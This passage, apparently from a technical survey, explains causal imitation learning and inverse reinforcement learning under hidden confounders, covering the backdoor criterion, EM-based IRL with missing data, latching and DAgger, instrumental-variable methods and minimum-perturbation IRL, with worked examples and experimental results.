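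The error is to use $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=1]$, the average result when the driver chose to accelerate, in place of $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X=1)]$, the average result if the car accelerates regardless of the light. The engineer needs the second quantity, which is 0.5. Unlike in the hospital example, where IRL inferred the wrong reward, the analyst here has the right reward, up to a positive factor that changes no decision. The policy is still bad because the average results in the record differ from the causal effects of the actions.

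All blind policies tie because the car in front brakes half the time. If it brakes only 10% of the time, always accelerating earns $0.9\alpha$, the clone earns $0.82\alpha$ and never accelerating earns $0.1\alpha$. Ordinary IRL still predicts $\alpha$ for all three, so it doesn't distinguish the best from the worst.

The same IRL method works well when there is no confounder. In another example from *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, the driver accelerates 90% of the time, operational error accounts for the rest, and the distance depends only on the driver's own action. The clone reproduces the errors and earns $0.9\alpha$, as the driver does. IRL infers that accelerating is always better and earns $\alpha$. To outdo the demonstrator, IRL has to predict the results of new behaviour, and the hidden light in the earlier example distorts that prediction.

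### When copying is safe

Zhang and colleagues give an exact test for whether an imitator can match an expert in a single decision. The test concerns backdoor paths, which are routes through the diagram from the action to the reward that begin with an arrow pointing into the action, such as $X\leftarrow L\to Y$. Along such a path, the expert's action carries information about the reward that does not come from the action's effects.

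A set of recorded inputs $Z$ passes the test, called the π-backdoor criterion, if the imitator's policy can use those inputs and

$$(Y\perp X\mid Z)\ \text{in}\ \mathcal{G}_{\underline{X}},$$

where $\mathcal{G}_{\underline{X}}$ is the diagram with all arrows out of $X$ deleted. In words, once we ignore everything the action causes, knowing $Z$ must make the action uninformative about the reward. If some set passes, the imitator should copy the expert's action frequencies given that set, $\pi(x\mid z)=P(x\mid z)$.

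To see why this is enough, split the imitator's results by input and action:

$$P(y\mid do(\pi))=\sum_{z,x}P(z)\,\pi(x\mid z)\,P(y\mid do(x),z)=\sum_{z,x}P(z)\,P(x\mid z)\,P(y\mid x,z)=P(y).$$

The middle step replaces the policy with the expert's frequencies, which it equals by construction. It also replaces $P(y\mid do(x),z)$ with $P(y\mid x,z)$. These are equal because every backdoor path is blocked, so seeing an action and performing it lead to the same results. The imitator may still act differently from the expert on a given occasion, but the distribution of rewards is identical.

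The criterion is also necessary for imitability. Zhang and colleagues count an expert's performance as imitable only if the record determines a policy that matches the expert in every world with the given diagram. If no set of inputs passes the test, the imitator fails in at least one such world, where the reward depends on whether the action agrees with the hidden variable, as it does on the highway. A failed test therefore rules out a guarantee based on the diagram alone, though an imitator might still do fine in a particular world.

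In the highway case, nothing in the footage blocks $X\leftarrow L\to Y$, so the test fails. If the light affected the driver's actions but not the reward, the arrow $L\to Y$ would disappear, and this path with it, so the recorded speeds and positions would pass the test. In the two-variable version, $Y$ would then equal $X$, and the driver would hold back at every brake light for no good reason. The driver and the coin-tossing clone would both earn $0.5\alpha$. The entropy floor is 0.693 nats whether or not the light affects the reward, because the actions are equally unpredictable. The amount of missing context therefore doesn't determine whether its absence does harm.

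This harmless case is of limited use, because a driver who always chooses well wouldn't react to something irrelevant to the reward, except to break a tie. For such a driver, missing context is harmless mainly when it was a cue to something the camera also recorded. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example. A driver responds to car horns, which the dataset omits, but the horns depend only on the cars in front, behind and to the side. An imitator that sees all those cars can work out when the horn would sound and match the driver perfectly. Without the side camera, its average reward drops from 1 to 0.5.

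### Matching the expert without knowing the score

A policy's reward is *identifiable* if the record and the diagram together determine it. Zhang and colleagues show that neither identifiability nor imitability implies the other, so an imitator can succeed without being able to work out how well its policy would do.

Suppose the action affects an intermediate variable $W$, which affects the reward, and nothing is confounded. If the dataset omits the reward, nobody can calculate how well any policy would do. But a policy that copies the expert's action frequencies still performs as well as the expert, because it produces the same reward distribution, whatever the reward is.

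Now suppose the dataset includes the reward, but a hidden variable affects both the reward and the action. The analyst can estimate how $X$ changes $W$, then how $W$ changes $Y$, and combine the two. This method, the front-door formula, makes every policy's reward identifiable. But there may still be no policy that matches the expert. Zhang and colleagues give an example where the expert gets a reward of 1 and every imitator gets 0.5.

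An imitator can sometimes use the numbers in a dataset to match the expert when the diagram alone is not enough to find a matching policy. In another example with the same diagram, the expert gets the good result 82% of the time, and the front-door formula shows that always choosing $X=0$ would do equally well. The imitator can match the expert's results with that policy, even though it behaves quite differently. If the reward was not recorded, the imitator can instead use a recorded variable that carries all of the action's influence on the reward. Neither method works in the brake light example, because the action affects the distance directly and the light confounds the two.

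### Several decisions in a row

Kumor and colleagues extend the test to sequences of decisions, such as those in driving. They check each action in a diagram where all later actions follow the imitator's policy. An action passes if its recorded inputs block the backdoor paths, as before, or if it no longer influences the reward.

The second possibility means that an imitator can make some mistakes. Suppose a driver sees brake lights far ahead and slows down. This changes the gap in front, which the driver then uses to make a second decision. The drone misses the lights, but before the second decision it films the queue of cars that caused them. If only the queue and the second decision affect the reward, the imitator can guess at the first decision and base the second on the queue. It has to ignore the gap, because the gap now reflects its own bad guess. If the queue comes into view only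 after the second decision, the guarantee no longer holds.

Kumor and colleagues prove that the extended criterion is again necessary and sufficient. They also give an algorithm that finds suitable inputs, if any exist, in time polynomial in the size of the diagram.

### Inverse reinforcement learning with a diagram

A cloned policy can at best match its demonstrator, but inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can produce one that does better. *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents a method designed to keep this ability. The method, which Bareinboim and colleagues restate in 2026, has three steps.

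The analyst first uses the diagram to find inputs for each action that pass the backdoor test. The second step is to discard inputs one at a time until removing any more would make the test fail. What remains is a minimal admissible set. Finally, the analyst solves the game from before, but only over the policies $\Pi'$ that use these inputs:

$$\nu^*=\min_{\pi\in\Pi'}\max_{R\in\mathcal{R}}\sum_y R(y)\,\big(P(y)-P_\pi(y)\big).$$

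Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the family of rewards the analyst considers possible, $P(y)$ is how often each outcome occurred under the expert, and $P_\pi(y)$ is how often it would occur under the new policy. For a single decision,

$$P_\pi(y)=\sum_{x,z}P(z)\,\pi(x\mid z)\,P(y\mid x,z),$$

and every term on the right comes from the record or from the policy itself. Existing IRL algorithms can then solve the game without modification.

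The second step is only tidying when there is one decision, but it can be essential when there are several. IRL has to predict the results of things the expert never did, while cloning only reproduces what the expert did. An input that is harmless for cloning can make those predictions impossible, because the recorded data may not determine what would happen if an early action responded to that input in a new way.

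The method doesn't solve the brake-light case. It fails at the first step because no recorded input blocks the path through the light, so there is no admissible set to trim. That is still better than ordinary IRL, which returns a policy with a false assurance that it matches the expert. No algorithm could do more with this footage, because every policy without access to the light earns $0.5\alpha$, so the engineer needs a camera that records the light.

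Causal IRL also has a different aim from the alignment proposal that motivated much of the interest in IRL. Its inner step picks the reward that makes the imitator look worst, rather than estimating what the driver wants. If the family of possible rewards is broad, a policy can be safe under all those rewards while the analyst learns very little about the driver's preferences.

### How large is the effect in simulations?

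Zhang and colleagues tested their criterion on a modified version of the highway data. The imitator could see the speed of the car in front and whether a car on the left was braking. The left-hand car responds to the same unrecorded tail light and to the weather, which also affects the reward. Using the left-hand car's braking is a mistake because either the light or the weather could have caused it, so learning that the car braked makes the two causes informative about each other. This opens a path from the driver's action, through the light and the weather, to the reward.

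The distance between the imitator's and the expert's reward distributions, where 0 means they are identical, was 0.0018 when the imitator used only the front car's speed and 0.2937 when it used everything recorded. A second test replaced an intermediate variable with images of handwritten digits and had the imitator match a recorded stand-in for the reward. This method gave a distance of 0.0634, compared with 0.1900 for ordinary cloning.

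To test less hand-picked cases, Kumor and colleagues randomly generated 10,000 models for each of four causal diagrams. In every model, they replaced the expert with clones that used different inputs and recorded the difference in average reward. Bareinboim and colleagues reported the same results in 2026.

| Diagram | Inputs that pass the test | The expert's own inputs, where recorded | All recorded inputs |
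|---|---|---|---|
| One recorded variable is misleading | 0.04% | 0.05% | 0.13% |
| The expert makes no direct use of a variable the clone needs | 0.05% | 0.20% | 0.05% |
| A later action can make up for an earlier one | 0.04% | 0.27% | 0.26% |
| No guarantee is possible | None exist | 0.19% | 0.19% |

The criterion does as well as or better than the alternatives wherever it applies. Neither simple rule is reliable, since using every input fails in the first diagram and using the inputs the expert used fails in the second. In random models, however, the errors are small, even allowing for a spread of up to 0.40% between models. A clone with the wrong inputs loses about a quarter of a percent of the expert's reward on average, whereas the brake-light clone loses half. The criterion protects against a worst case that random models seldom come close to.

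Bareinboim and colleagues also tested causal IRL on an artificial problem with two decisions and five binary outcomes. They had the algorithm assume that the reward never falls as two of the outcomes increase. Causal IRL beat the expert, causal cloning matched it, and the ordinary versions of both did worse than the expert.

### Where does the diagram come from?

All of these methods need a causal diagram, and the analyst may not have one. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) note in *Causal Machine Learning* that the assumptions behind such methods are in many cases "untestable with the data at hand". Suppose that on another road, drivers accelerate at random and the distance stays good whatever they do. The footage would be exactly the same as on the road with the brake light, with acceleration half the time and $Y=1$ throughout. On this other road, ordinary IRL would be right that every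 policy is as good as the driver's. The analyst needs knowledge from outside the footage to tell the two roads apart.

Kumor and colleagues accept that their method needs a diagram but call this "a fundamental requirement", because in their view no one can draw conclusions about a system with hidden variables without extra knowledge. The two roads show that they're right about this, but that doesn't help an analyst who lacks the knowledge. A wrong diagram can be worse than none because it gives false confidence in the result. If the analyst leaves out an arrow from a confounder to the action, inputs that should fail the test may pass it.

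In *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Ruan and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, acknowledge that the causal structure "might not always be available" and derive bounds on what the record leaves undetermined. In the brake light example, the driver accelerated half the time and it went well, so always accelerating would go well at least half the time. The record doesn't show what would have happened in the other half, so the reward for always accelerating is somewhere between $0.5\alpha$ and $\alpha$. The true value is $0.5\alpha$, but ordinary IRL uses $\alpha$.

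Limits like these can support a guarantee if hidden variables confound only the reward or only the transitions from one state to the next, and the analyst knows which. The algorithm then looks for a policy that does at least as well as the expert in the worst case within the limits. If hidden variables may confound both, Ruan and colleagues prove that no policy is guaranteed to do as well as the expert. Provided that every combination of events has some chance of occurring, any record is consistent with a world where every imitator does worse.

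Another obstacle was the length of real tasks. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, found that the exact method took 4.1 hours to choose the inputs for a 2,000-step task. They instead solve the problem for a short window and slide it along the task, which takes seconds. This shortcut is valid if the causal structure repeats at every step and no hidden influence lasts longer than the window.

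The approach was tested on a simulated four-legged robot that has to cross a maze in wind. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the imitator has only a compass that the wind deflects. The causal methods ignore the compass. In the medium-sized maze, the four causal methods reached the goal in 74% to 91% of attempts, compared with 88% for the expert. Their ordinary counterparts, which used the compass, never reached the goal. In a larger maze, the expert succeeded 56% of the time, the causal methods succeeded between 7% and 59% of the time, and the ordinary methods never succeeded.

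These results depend on the wind changing between training and deployment. When the wind behaved as it had in the demonstrations, the ordinary methods did about as well as the causal ones, so testing under those conditions would not have exposed the problem. Using the compass could help when the wind deflected it only slightly. At 15% of the usual strength, one method succeeded 80.5% of the time with the compass and 76.6% without it. The causal methods' advantage was also much smaller for a simulated humanoid in a large maze, where the expert reached only 7%, ordinary cloning 5% and the best causal methods 8%.

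Tagor and colleagues still assume that the analyst knows the diagram, and they describe learning it from data as an open problem. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) work without a diagram, using the recorded history of each trajectory to separate the expert's real responses from hidden noise. Tagor and colleagues point out that such methods instead require stronger assumptions about the hidden variables, such as how long their influence lasts.

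## Robot demonstrations whose hidden information can be recovered

Recorded data sometimes contains information about a missing variable. For example, someone sorting fruit grips the ripe pieces gently, and a camera can't record force. But a gentle grip takes slightly longer than a firm one, so an analyst who knows how long each kind of grip tends to take can get some evidence from the footage about how firmly the person gripped each piece.

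Bogert, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data*, built an IRL algorithm on this idea.

### Fill the gaps, refit the reward, repeat

The algorithm assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s,a)=\sum_k\theta_k\phi_k(s,a)$. A feature $\phi_k$ is 1 when a particular event occurs, such as the sorter handling a clay ball gently, and 0 otherwise. The weight $\theta_k$ measures how much the demonstrator cares about that event. When the demonstrations are fully recorded, a standard method called maximum entropy IRL counts how often each feature occurs in them and finds weights for which the predicted behavior matches those counts on average.

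When parts of the demonstrations are missing, so are some of the counts. One could skip the gaps, but then a feature that occurs only in the hidden parts gets no weight at all. Bogert and colleagues instead use expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. It starts from random weights. Given the visible part $Y$ of a demonstration, the current weights and the known dynamics, it works out how probable each possible hidden part $Z$ is, and averages the feature counts accordingly:

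$$\hat\phi_k=\sum_Y \tilde P(Y)\sum_Z P(Z\mid Y;\theta)\,\phi_k(Y,Z),$$

where $\tilde P(Y)$ is how often $Y$ occurred and $\phi_k(Y,Z)$ is the count for the completed demonstration. It then refits the weights as if these averages were real counts. The new weights change the probabilities of the hidden parts, so the algorithm repeats both steps until the weights stop changing.

Suppose a person picks up ten clay balls, eight slowly and two quickly. The analyst knows that 80% of gentle grips are slow, compared with 20% of firm ones. The starting reward makes gentle and firm grips equally likely. By Bayes' rule, each slow grip was gentle with probability 0.8 and each quick one with probability 0.2, so the expected number of gentle grips is $8\times0.8+2\times0.2=6.8$. The algorithm raises the reward for gentle handling until the policy grips gently 68% of the time. Starting from 68%, the same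 timings give 79%, and the next round gives 84%. The rate keeps rising towards 100%, the only rate at which we'd expect eight slow grips out of ten.

If both grips instead take equally long, the timings don't show which grip was used. The expected number of gentle grips is then five, the refitted reward is the same as before, and the algorithm stops where it started. It would also have stopped at 90% if it had started there, because EM can only combine evidence that is already in the record.

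### A fugitive in a forest and a robot with clay balls

Bogert and colleagues first tested the method in a simulation where a drone watched a fugitive cross a grid of twelve sectors to reach a safe sector. Forest hid the fugitive in some sectors. Each run lasted five steps, and the algorithm used up to 50 runs. The researchers measured how much value the fugitive would lose by following the best policy for the inferred reward instead of the best policy for the true reward.

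When the same sectors were hidden in every run, EM's error fell to zero, but the method that skips gaps kept a large error regardless of the number of runs. An older method did as well as EM, but it works only if the hidden sectors stay the same. When the forest changed from run to run, EM was the only one of the three methods that still applied.

The second test used real people and a real robot arm. A person sorted 24 balls by colour into two bins. Half the balls were soft clay, which a firm grip deforms, and half were hard. Cameras and motion-capture markers recorded where the hand went and how long each movement took, but not how firmly it gripped. Each algorithm inferred a reward from a single sorting session, and the robot then used that reward to plan its behaviour.

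| What the algorithm did about the grip | Correctly sorted | Dropped | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 23 | 1 | 11 |
| Used the older method for fixed blind spots | 21 | 3 | 5 |
| Inferred it with EM | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| Had it in the record | 23 | 1 | 0 |

The robot was clumsier than the person, dropping balls 17% of the time with a gentle grip and 11% with a firm one. A firm grip was therefore the better choice unless the reward favored a gentle grip enough to outweigh the extra drops. The reward inferred with EM favored it enough, and the robot behaved exactly as well as when the grip was recorded.

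The rewards were less alike. With the grip recorded, gentle handling of red and green clay each got a weight of about 0.50. With EM, the weights were 0.37 for red and 0.01 for green. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, so the weights needn't match, and even 0.01 was evidently enough to make the robot careful. But someone who took the weights as the sorter's preferences would conclude that gentle handling mattered 34 times as much for red clay as for green.

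### What the analyst has to know already

The algorithm needs a lot of information in advance. Bogert and colleagues gave it the possible states and actions, the transition probabilities and a list of features that included gentle handling of each type of ball. So the analyst knew which variable was missing, what values it could take and how it affected the timings. In the hospital example, the analyst would have to know that blood pressure was missing and how it affected something else in the dataset, so the method couldn't help an analyst who didn't suspect that anything was missing.

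*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (Shahryari and Doshi, 2017) later relaxed some of these requirements by extending EM to a learner that gets only noisy signals, such as a hidden robot that hears a guard's footsteps but rarely sees the guard. The method still requires the probability of each sound in each situation. It also has to consider every path the guard might have taken, and the number of paths grows exponentially with time. With four possible moves per step, there are 1,024 sequences of moves over five steps and more than a trillion over twenty.

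In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (2021), Bogert and Doshi used random sampling to avoid this sum and let the algorithm refine its model of the camera as it ran. In their simulation, a robot learns to sort onions by watching another robot. People walk in front of the camera, one in a shirt the colour of the robot's gripper, and other onions lie about. A mirror behind the sorting robot sometimes shows an onion that the camera can't see directly, and the algorithm can learn to use these reflections.

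Given rough probabilities for what had caused each detection, the algorithm had very little error after four demonstrations. With the true states and actions, it would have needed only two, one with a good onion and one with a blemished onion. When it had no information about which detections came from the robot, more demonstrations didn't help. The method also requires a complete list of the things that might clutter the view, so it wouldn't work in an ordinary warehouse, where unlisted objects might appear.

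### A hidden context that stays the same

The analyst needs less prior knowledge if the hidden variable keeps the same value for a long time, because its effects then accumulate. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* to explain why robots often imitate better-informed experts successfully, despite negative results such as the π-backdoor criterion. In their setting, each episode has a fixed context that the expert knows and the learner doesn't. The learner may be wrong at first, but it can work out the context from the episode's history.

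Adding the history to a cloned policy can backfire. In the hospital example, repeating the last treatment worked well for patients who came four times with unchanged blood pressure, but only because a doctor had chosen that treatment. If the clone treats patients by itself, it gives everyone B on the first visit and then repeats its own choice, so it's right for 75% of patients and wrong on all four visits for the rest. Researchers have seen self-driving systems repeat their own steering, braking and acceleration in this way, and call it latching.

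Swamy and colleagues analyse latching with a game in which a player repeatedly chooses one of five levers. One lever is correct for the whole episode, and the expert knows which. After each pull, the player gets a signal that the lever was right or wrong, but the signal is sometimes false. A clone trained on the expert's histories in effect calculates the probability that lever $c$ is correct as

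$$p(c\mid\text{history})\;\propto\;p(c)\prod_i \pi_E(a_i\mid c)\,P(o_i\mid a_i,c),$$

where $a_i$ is the lever at pull $i$, $o_i$ is the signal and $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. This is correct for the expert's histories, because an expert who pulls a lever probably knows that it's the right one. When the clone plays, it chose the levers itself, so the factor $\pi_E(a_i\mid c)$ should be left out.

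Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and the signal is false 30% of the time. The clone pulls lever 1 at random and receives the signal "wrong". Without the extra factor, the probability that lever 1 is correct falls from 20% to 10%. With the factor, it rises to 79%, because the clone treats its own random pull as an expert's choice. Pulling lever 1 again multiplies the odds that it is correct by about 15, even if the signal is "wrong" again. The signals would outweigh the clone's own actions in the long run only if they were false no more than about 2% of the time.

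This explains the abrupt changes that Swamy and colleagues found when they varied the two error rates. After 2,000 pulls, the clone either matched the expert or was still pulling its first lever, which is correct only 20% of the time. A small change in either rate could switch the outcome. A worse expert sometimes produced a better clone, because its actions are weaker evidence about the right lever. The learner that left out the extra factor matched the expert whenever the signals carried any information.

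### Learning from the learner's own attempts

Instead of doing this calculation explicitly, a learner can get the same benefit by training on histories it produced itself. In DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, the learner acts, an expert labels each situation it reached with the right action, and the learner retrains on the old and new data together. The dataset then includes histories in which the learner pulled lever 1 and the expert's label was lever 4, so the learner stops treating its own past actions as evidence.

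The other option is for the learner to practise in the environment or a simulator, without consulting the expert again, and adjust its policy until its results match the expert's. Maximum entropy IRL works this way, which gives it an advantage over cloning that doesn't depend on what the reward means.

Swamy and colleagues prove that, for both approaches, the average shortfall against the expert in a long episode depends only on the errors that remain late in the episode. But their bound for cloning adds up all the errors from the start. In their example, a walker on a cliff has a $1/(t+1)$ chance of a fatal slip at step $t$. Slips become rarer, but the chance of surviving $t$ steps is also $1/(t+1)$, so after 1,000 steps the walker has almost certainly fallen.

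The better guarantee has two conditions. The history must eventually reveal enough about the context, and the learner must be able to recover from its early mistakes. The second condition is easy to meet with levers, where a wrong pull wastes only one turn, but a learner driving a car may be unable to recover from a mistake.

The researchers also tested two simulated robots that had to run at a target speed, which changed between episodes. For a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah, the expert received the target speed as input, while the learner received only a signal of whether the robot was running too fast or too slowly. For a four-legged robot called Ant, the target was hidden for the first 200 steps and then revealed. All learners started with 25 demonstrations, and those with a history received the last five states and four actions.

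History made the cloned policies worse on both robots, but it did not make DAgger's worse. By the end of the episode, DAgger predicted the expert's actions better with history than without it. When Ant's target speed appeared at step 200, DAgger's errors also fell more sharply than the clone's. The comparison isn't quite fair. Both methods had the same amount of computation, but on HalfCheetah DAgger also got expert labels for 180 further episodes, so some of its advantage could come from having more data.

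Those labels are easy to get if the expert is a program. Engineers often train one in simulation, where it has access to everything, then use it to teach a robot that has only cameras. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) uses such a teacher for a robot that retrieves objects from a pile, where scenes that look the same to the robot can require different pushes. A doctor, by contrast, would have to label thousands of cases created by an algorithm's mistakes, and would need to know each patient's blood pressure to do so.

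### Using old history as an instrument

If nobody can query the expert or practise in the environment, the analyst has only the recorded demonstrations. Shao and colleagues address this case, and they also allow for hidden variables that the expert didn't know about. Their example is an airline. The staff who set ticket prices know about holidays and local events, which the dataset omits. The final price also includes fluctuating operating costs, which neither the staff nor the analyst can see at the time. The recorded action is therefore

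$$a_t=\pi_E(s_t,u^o_t)+u^\varepsilon_t,$$

where $s_t$ is the recorded state, $u^o_t$ is what only the expert observed and $u^\varepsilon_t$ is noise that nobody observed. The noise is a problem because it affects the state as well as the action.

For example, suppose profit is $s=z-u$, where $z$ depends on past demand and $u$ is an unpredictable cost that is uncorrelated with $z$ and has the same variance. The staff raise the price by 1 for each extra unit of profit, and the cost adds $2u$ to the final price, so the recorded price is $s+2u=z+u$. Since $z-u$ and $z+u$ are uncorrelated, a linear clone would give profit no weight, as if the staff ignored it.

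Economists handle this with an instrument, a variable that changes the input but is unrelated to the noise. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* gives the example of estimating how ticket prices affect sales. Both rise during holidays, so a simple comparison might suggest that high prices attract customers. Fuel costs change the price without changing how much people want to fly, so the price changes they cause can be used to estimate the effect of price on sales.

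In Shao and colleagues' method the instrument is the early part of the same trajectory. In the example above, past demand predicts $z$ but not $u$. When it predicts one more unit of profit, the price is on average 1 higher, which is the staff's true rule. In general, the policy $\pi_h$ has to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[a_t-\pi_h(h_t)\mid h_{t-k}\big]=0,$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to now and $h_{t-k}$ is the history up to $k$ steps ago. The algorithm first learns to generate plausible recent histories from the older one, then trains the policy on those. The full history also helps it to estimate $u^o_t$, so one record serves two purposes.

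This only works if the noise is unrelated to the noise $k$ steps earlier and is added to the expert's intended action rather than, say, multiplying it. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that assuming additive noise is unrealistic in much of healthcare. The method also estimates the expert's average action given the history, which is reasonable for prices but not for a driver who may pass an obstacle on either the left or the right.

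They prove that over $T$ steps the policy falls short of the expert by at most

$$T^2\big(c\,\varepsilon\,\nu+2\delta\big).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the training error, $\nu$ is larger when the instrument is weaker, $c$ depends on the noise, and $\delta$ measures how much of the expert's private information cannot be recovered from the history. For an episode of 500 steps, $T^2$ is 250,000. If each step's reward is between −1 and 1, the bound is informative only if the part in brackets is below 0.004.

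In experiments on a simulated ticket market and three simulated robots with changing target speeds, the method beat cloning with and without history, and also beat a method that handles the noise but ignores the expert's private information. In the ticket market, both kinds of cloning did little better than acting at random, and the advantage over the noise-only method nearly disappeared when the noise lasted 20 steps, because a history that old contains very little information about current demand.

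Two details make me cautious about these results. First, the researchers deliberately rescaled each robot's recorded position by the target speed so that the history would contain information about that speed, which may not be true of a real dataset. Second, the analyst has to choose $k$ and generally can't confirm the choice from the data. When the true value was 10, HalfCheetah scored 0.72 with $k=10$, 0.69 with $k=6$ and 0.35 with $k=5$, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is the expert without noise. The ticket market score dropped more at $k=6$, from 0.62 to 0.39, and was 0.07 at $k=1$. Choosing too large a value is safer than choosing too small a one, but it makes the instrument weaker.

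### When the hidden variable leaves no trace

All history-based methods fail if the hidden variable is redrawn before each decision and has no later effect. Balazadeh, Chidambaram and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity*, give a minimal example with two levers, where a coin toss before every pull decides which one gives a reward. Any strategy picks the wrong lever half the time, however much experience the learner has.

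If the context stays fixed and the learner can see its rewards, the expert's data is useful even without the context, because it shows which levers tend to be right and the learner can try those first. Balazadeh and colleagues found that the total reward lost to this trial and error is proportional to the entropy of the best action. If the experts are perfect, this entropy equals the entropy floor in the hospital example, so the floor also indicates how much the learner has left to learn by experience.

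Many real hidden variables can be only partly recovered. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) considers a hidden state that persists and affects the expert's action one step later, so that noisy measurements and recent history both contain information about it. If that information is weak, it may not change any decision. Suppose a patient's blood pressure category carries over from the last visit with probability $\rho$ and is otherwise redrawn, with the usual 25% chance of being low. After a visit where the doctor gave A, the chance that A is right again is $\rho+0.25(1-\rho)$, which exceeds one half only if $\rho$ is above one third. Below that, the best prediction is still B for every patient, so knowing the doctor's last treatment doesn't raise the maximum achievable accuracy.

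The timing of the trace also matters. An algorithm that has to act needs it before the decision, whereas an analyst who only wants to infer the reward can use what happened afterwards. In the brake-light example, an engineer can work out from the driver's action and the resulting distance whether the light was on, and so what the driver was responding to. This requires knowing how the distance depends on the light and the pedal. A car trained on the footage still couldn't detect the light before it had to act. The hospital's dataset has no such clue, because only the treatments in it depend on blood pressure.

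## Measuring missing context in simulated navigation and cancer treatment

If a missing variable leaves no trace in the record, an analyst can't recover it but may still want to know how much is missing. Benac and colleagues propose a way to estimate this without identifying the variable. They assume that the demonstrator chose well and look for the smallest change to the reward in each episode that makes the recorded actions look optimal. A large change would be a reason to collect better data or use algorithms designed for missing variables, while a small one would give more confidence in the dataset as it is.

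The method, minimum-perturbation IRL, does not require a causal diagram or a list of variables that might be missing. The researchers tested it on three navigation tasks and a cancer simulator before applying it to intensive-care records.

### The optimisation problem

Each episode $n$, such as one patient's treatment, gets its own list of numbers $z_n$, which stands for whatever the record omits about that episode. The reward can now depend on $z_n$ as well as on the recorded observation $x_{nt}$ at time $t$. The problem is then

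$$\min_{\{z_n\},\,\theta}\;\sum_n\|z_n\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{n,t}\big\|a_{nt}-\pi^*_{r_\theta}(z_n,x_{nt})\big\|\le\zeta,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the reward that all episodes share. The constraint adds up the mismatch between the recorded actions $a_{nt}$ and the optimal policy, and $\zeta$ is the most mismatch the analyst will accept. In practice the mismatch is the usual training loss, the negative log-probability of the recorded action.

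If every $z_n$ is zero, this is ordinary IRL, which can't get the mismatch below some value $\zeta_0$. To do better, some episodes need a nonzero $z_n$. Putting an episode's full list of actions in $z_n$ would always bring the mismatch to zero but would explain nothing, so the aim is to find out how much less information would be enough.

Each episode has only one $z_n$, even though the missing variable may change from hour to hour. But $z_n$ can have many entries, so it could in principle encode the variable's whole history.

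### Making the size mean something

The size of $z_n$ is meaningless if the algorithm can rescale it. Suppose the reward for action $a$ is $\phi_a z_n+\psi_a x_{nt}$, where the algorithm learns $\phi_a$ and $\psi_a$. Dividing every $z_n$ by 1,000 and multiplying every $\phi_a$ by 1,000 leaves every reward and decision unchanged. The algorithm could therefore make $z_n$ arbitrarily small, however much context was missing.

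Benac and colleagues prevent this by restricting how $z_n$ enters the reward:

$$r_\theta(z_n,x,a)=\bar r_\theta(x,a)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\Big(-\frac{\|x-\mu_k\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\,(z_n)_{k,a}.$$

The first term is the shared reward. The rest consists of $K$ bumps, called kernels, each centred on a point $\mu_k$ in the space of recorded observations. Each kernel has height 1 at its centre and fades with distance at a rate set by its width $\sigma$. The coefficient $(z_n)_{k,a}$ is the amount kernel $k$ adds to the reward for action $a$ at its centre in episode $n$. Because no learned multiplier scales it, a smaller coefficient always means a smaller change in the reward.

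The perturbation size is the sum of the absolute values of an episode's coefficients, averaged over all episodes. For example, if an episode's coefficients add 0.8 to the reward for turning left near one centre and subtract 0.4 from the reward for turning right, its sum is 1.2. Each coefficient counts once per episode, however many decisions it affects.

The units still depend on the temperature $\tau$ of the soft-optimal rule. Suppose turning left and turning right are equally good according to the shared reward. To make left 99% likely, the perturbation must give it an advantage of $\tau\ln 99$, which is about 1.38 at a temperature of 0.3 and 4.60 at a temperature of 1. The researchers use 0.3 throughout so that they can at least compare the sizes of perturbations with each other.

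### Fitting in two phases

In the first phase, the algorithm sets every $z_n$ to zero and runs ordinary IRL. It trains one neural network to represent the shared reward and another, called the critic, to estimate the value $Q$ of each action.

In the second phase, the algorithm freezes the shared reward and fits the perturbations, the kernel centres and the critic. It minimises a weighted sum of four terms instead of enforcing the constraint exactly. The first phase uses only the first two of these terms.

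| Term | What it penalises | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action matching | Giving the recorded actions a low probability | The perturbations could stay at zero |
| Bellman consistency | A gap between an action's value and its reward plus the value of what follows | The critic could copy the actions with no reward behind them |
| Perturbation size | Large coefficients and unnecessary kernels | The perturbations could be larger or more widespread than the behaviour requires |
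| Anchor | Changes to the critic's values at $z_n=0$ | The critic could improve without using the perturbations, which would hide the missing context |

The size term also makes it safe to start with too many kernels, because it pushes the coefficients of useless ones towards zero.

However, the rescaling problem can return through the critic. The reward is linear in $z_n$, but the critic determines the actions, and it is a neural network that takes $z_n$ as an input. It could learn to respond strongly to a tiny $z_n$. The anchor applies only at $z_n=0$, so only the Bellman term counteracts this. Benac and colleagues acknowledge that the Bellman and anchor errors must stay small for $z_n$ to be meaningful. They report the accuracy, the likelihood of the actions and the perturbation size, but not these two errors.

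### Robots with a hidden destination

In the simplest test, a robot starts near the middle of the bottom edge of a square room, goes up to a central area and then has to reach the left or right wall. A hidden bit, fixed for the whole episode, determines which wall earns the reward. The expert knows the bit, but the learner sees only the robot's position.

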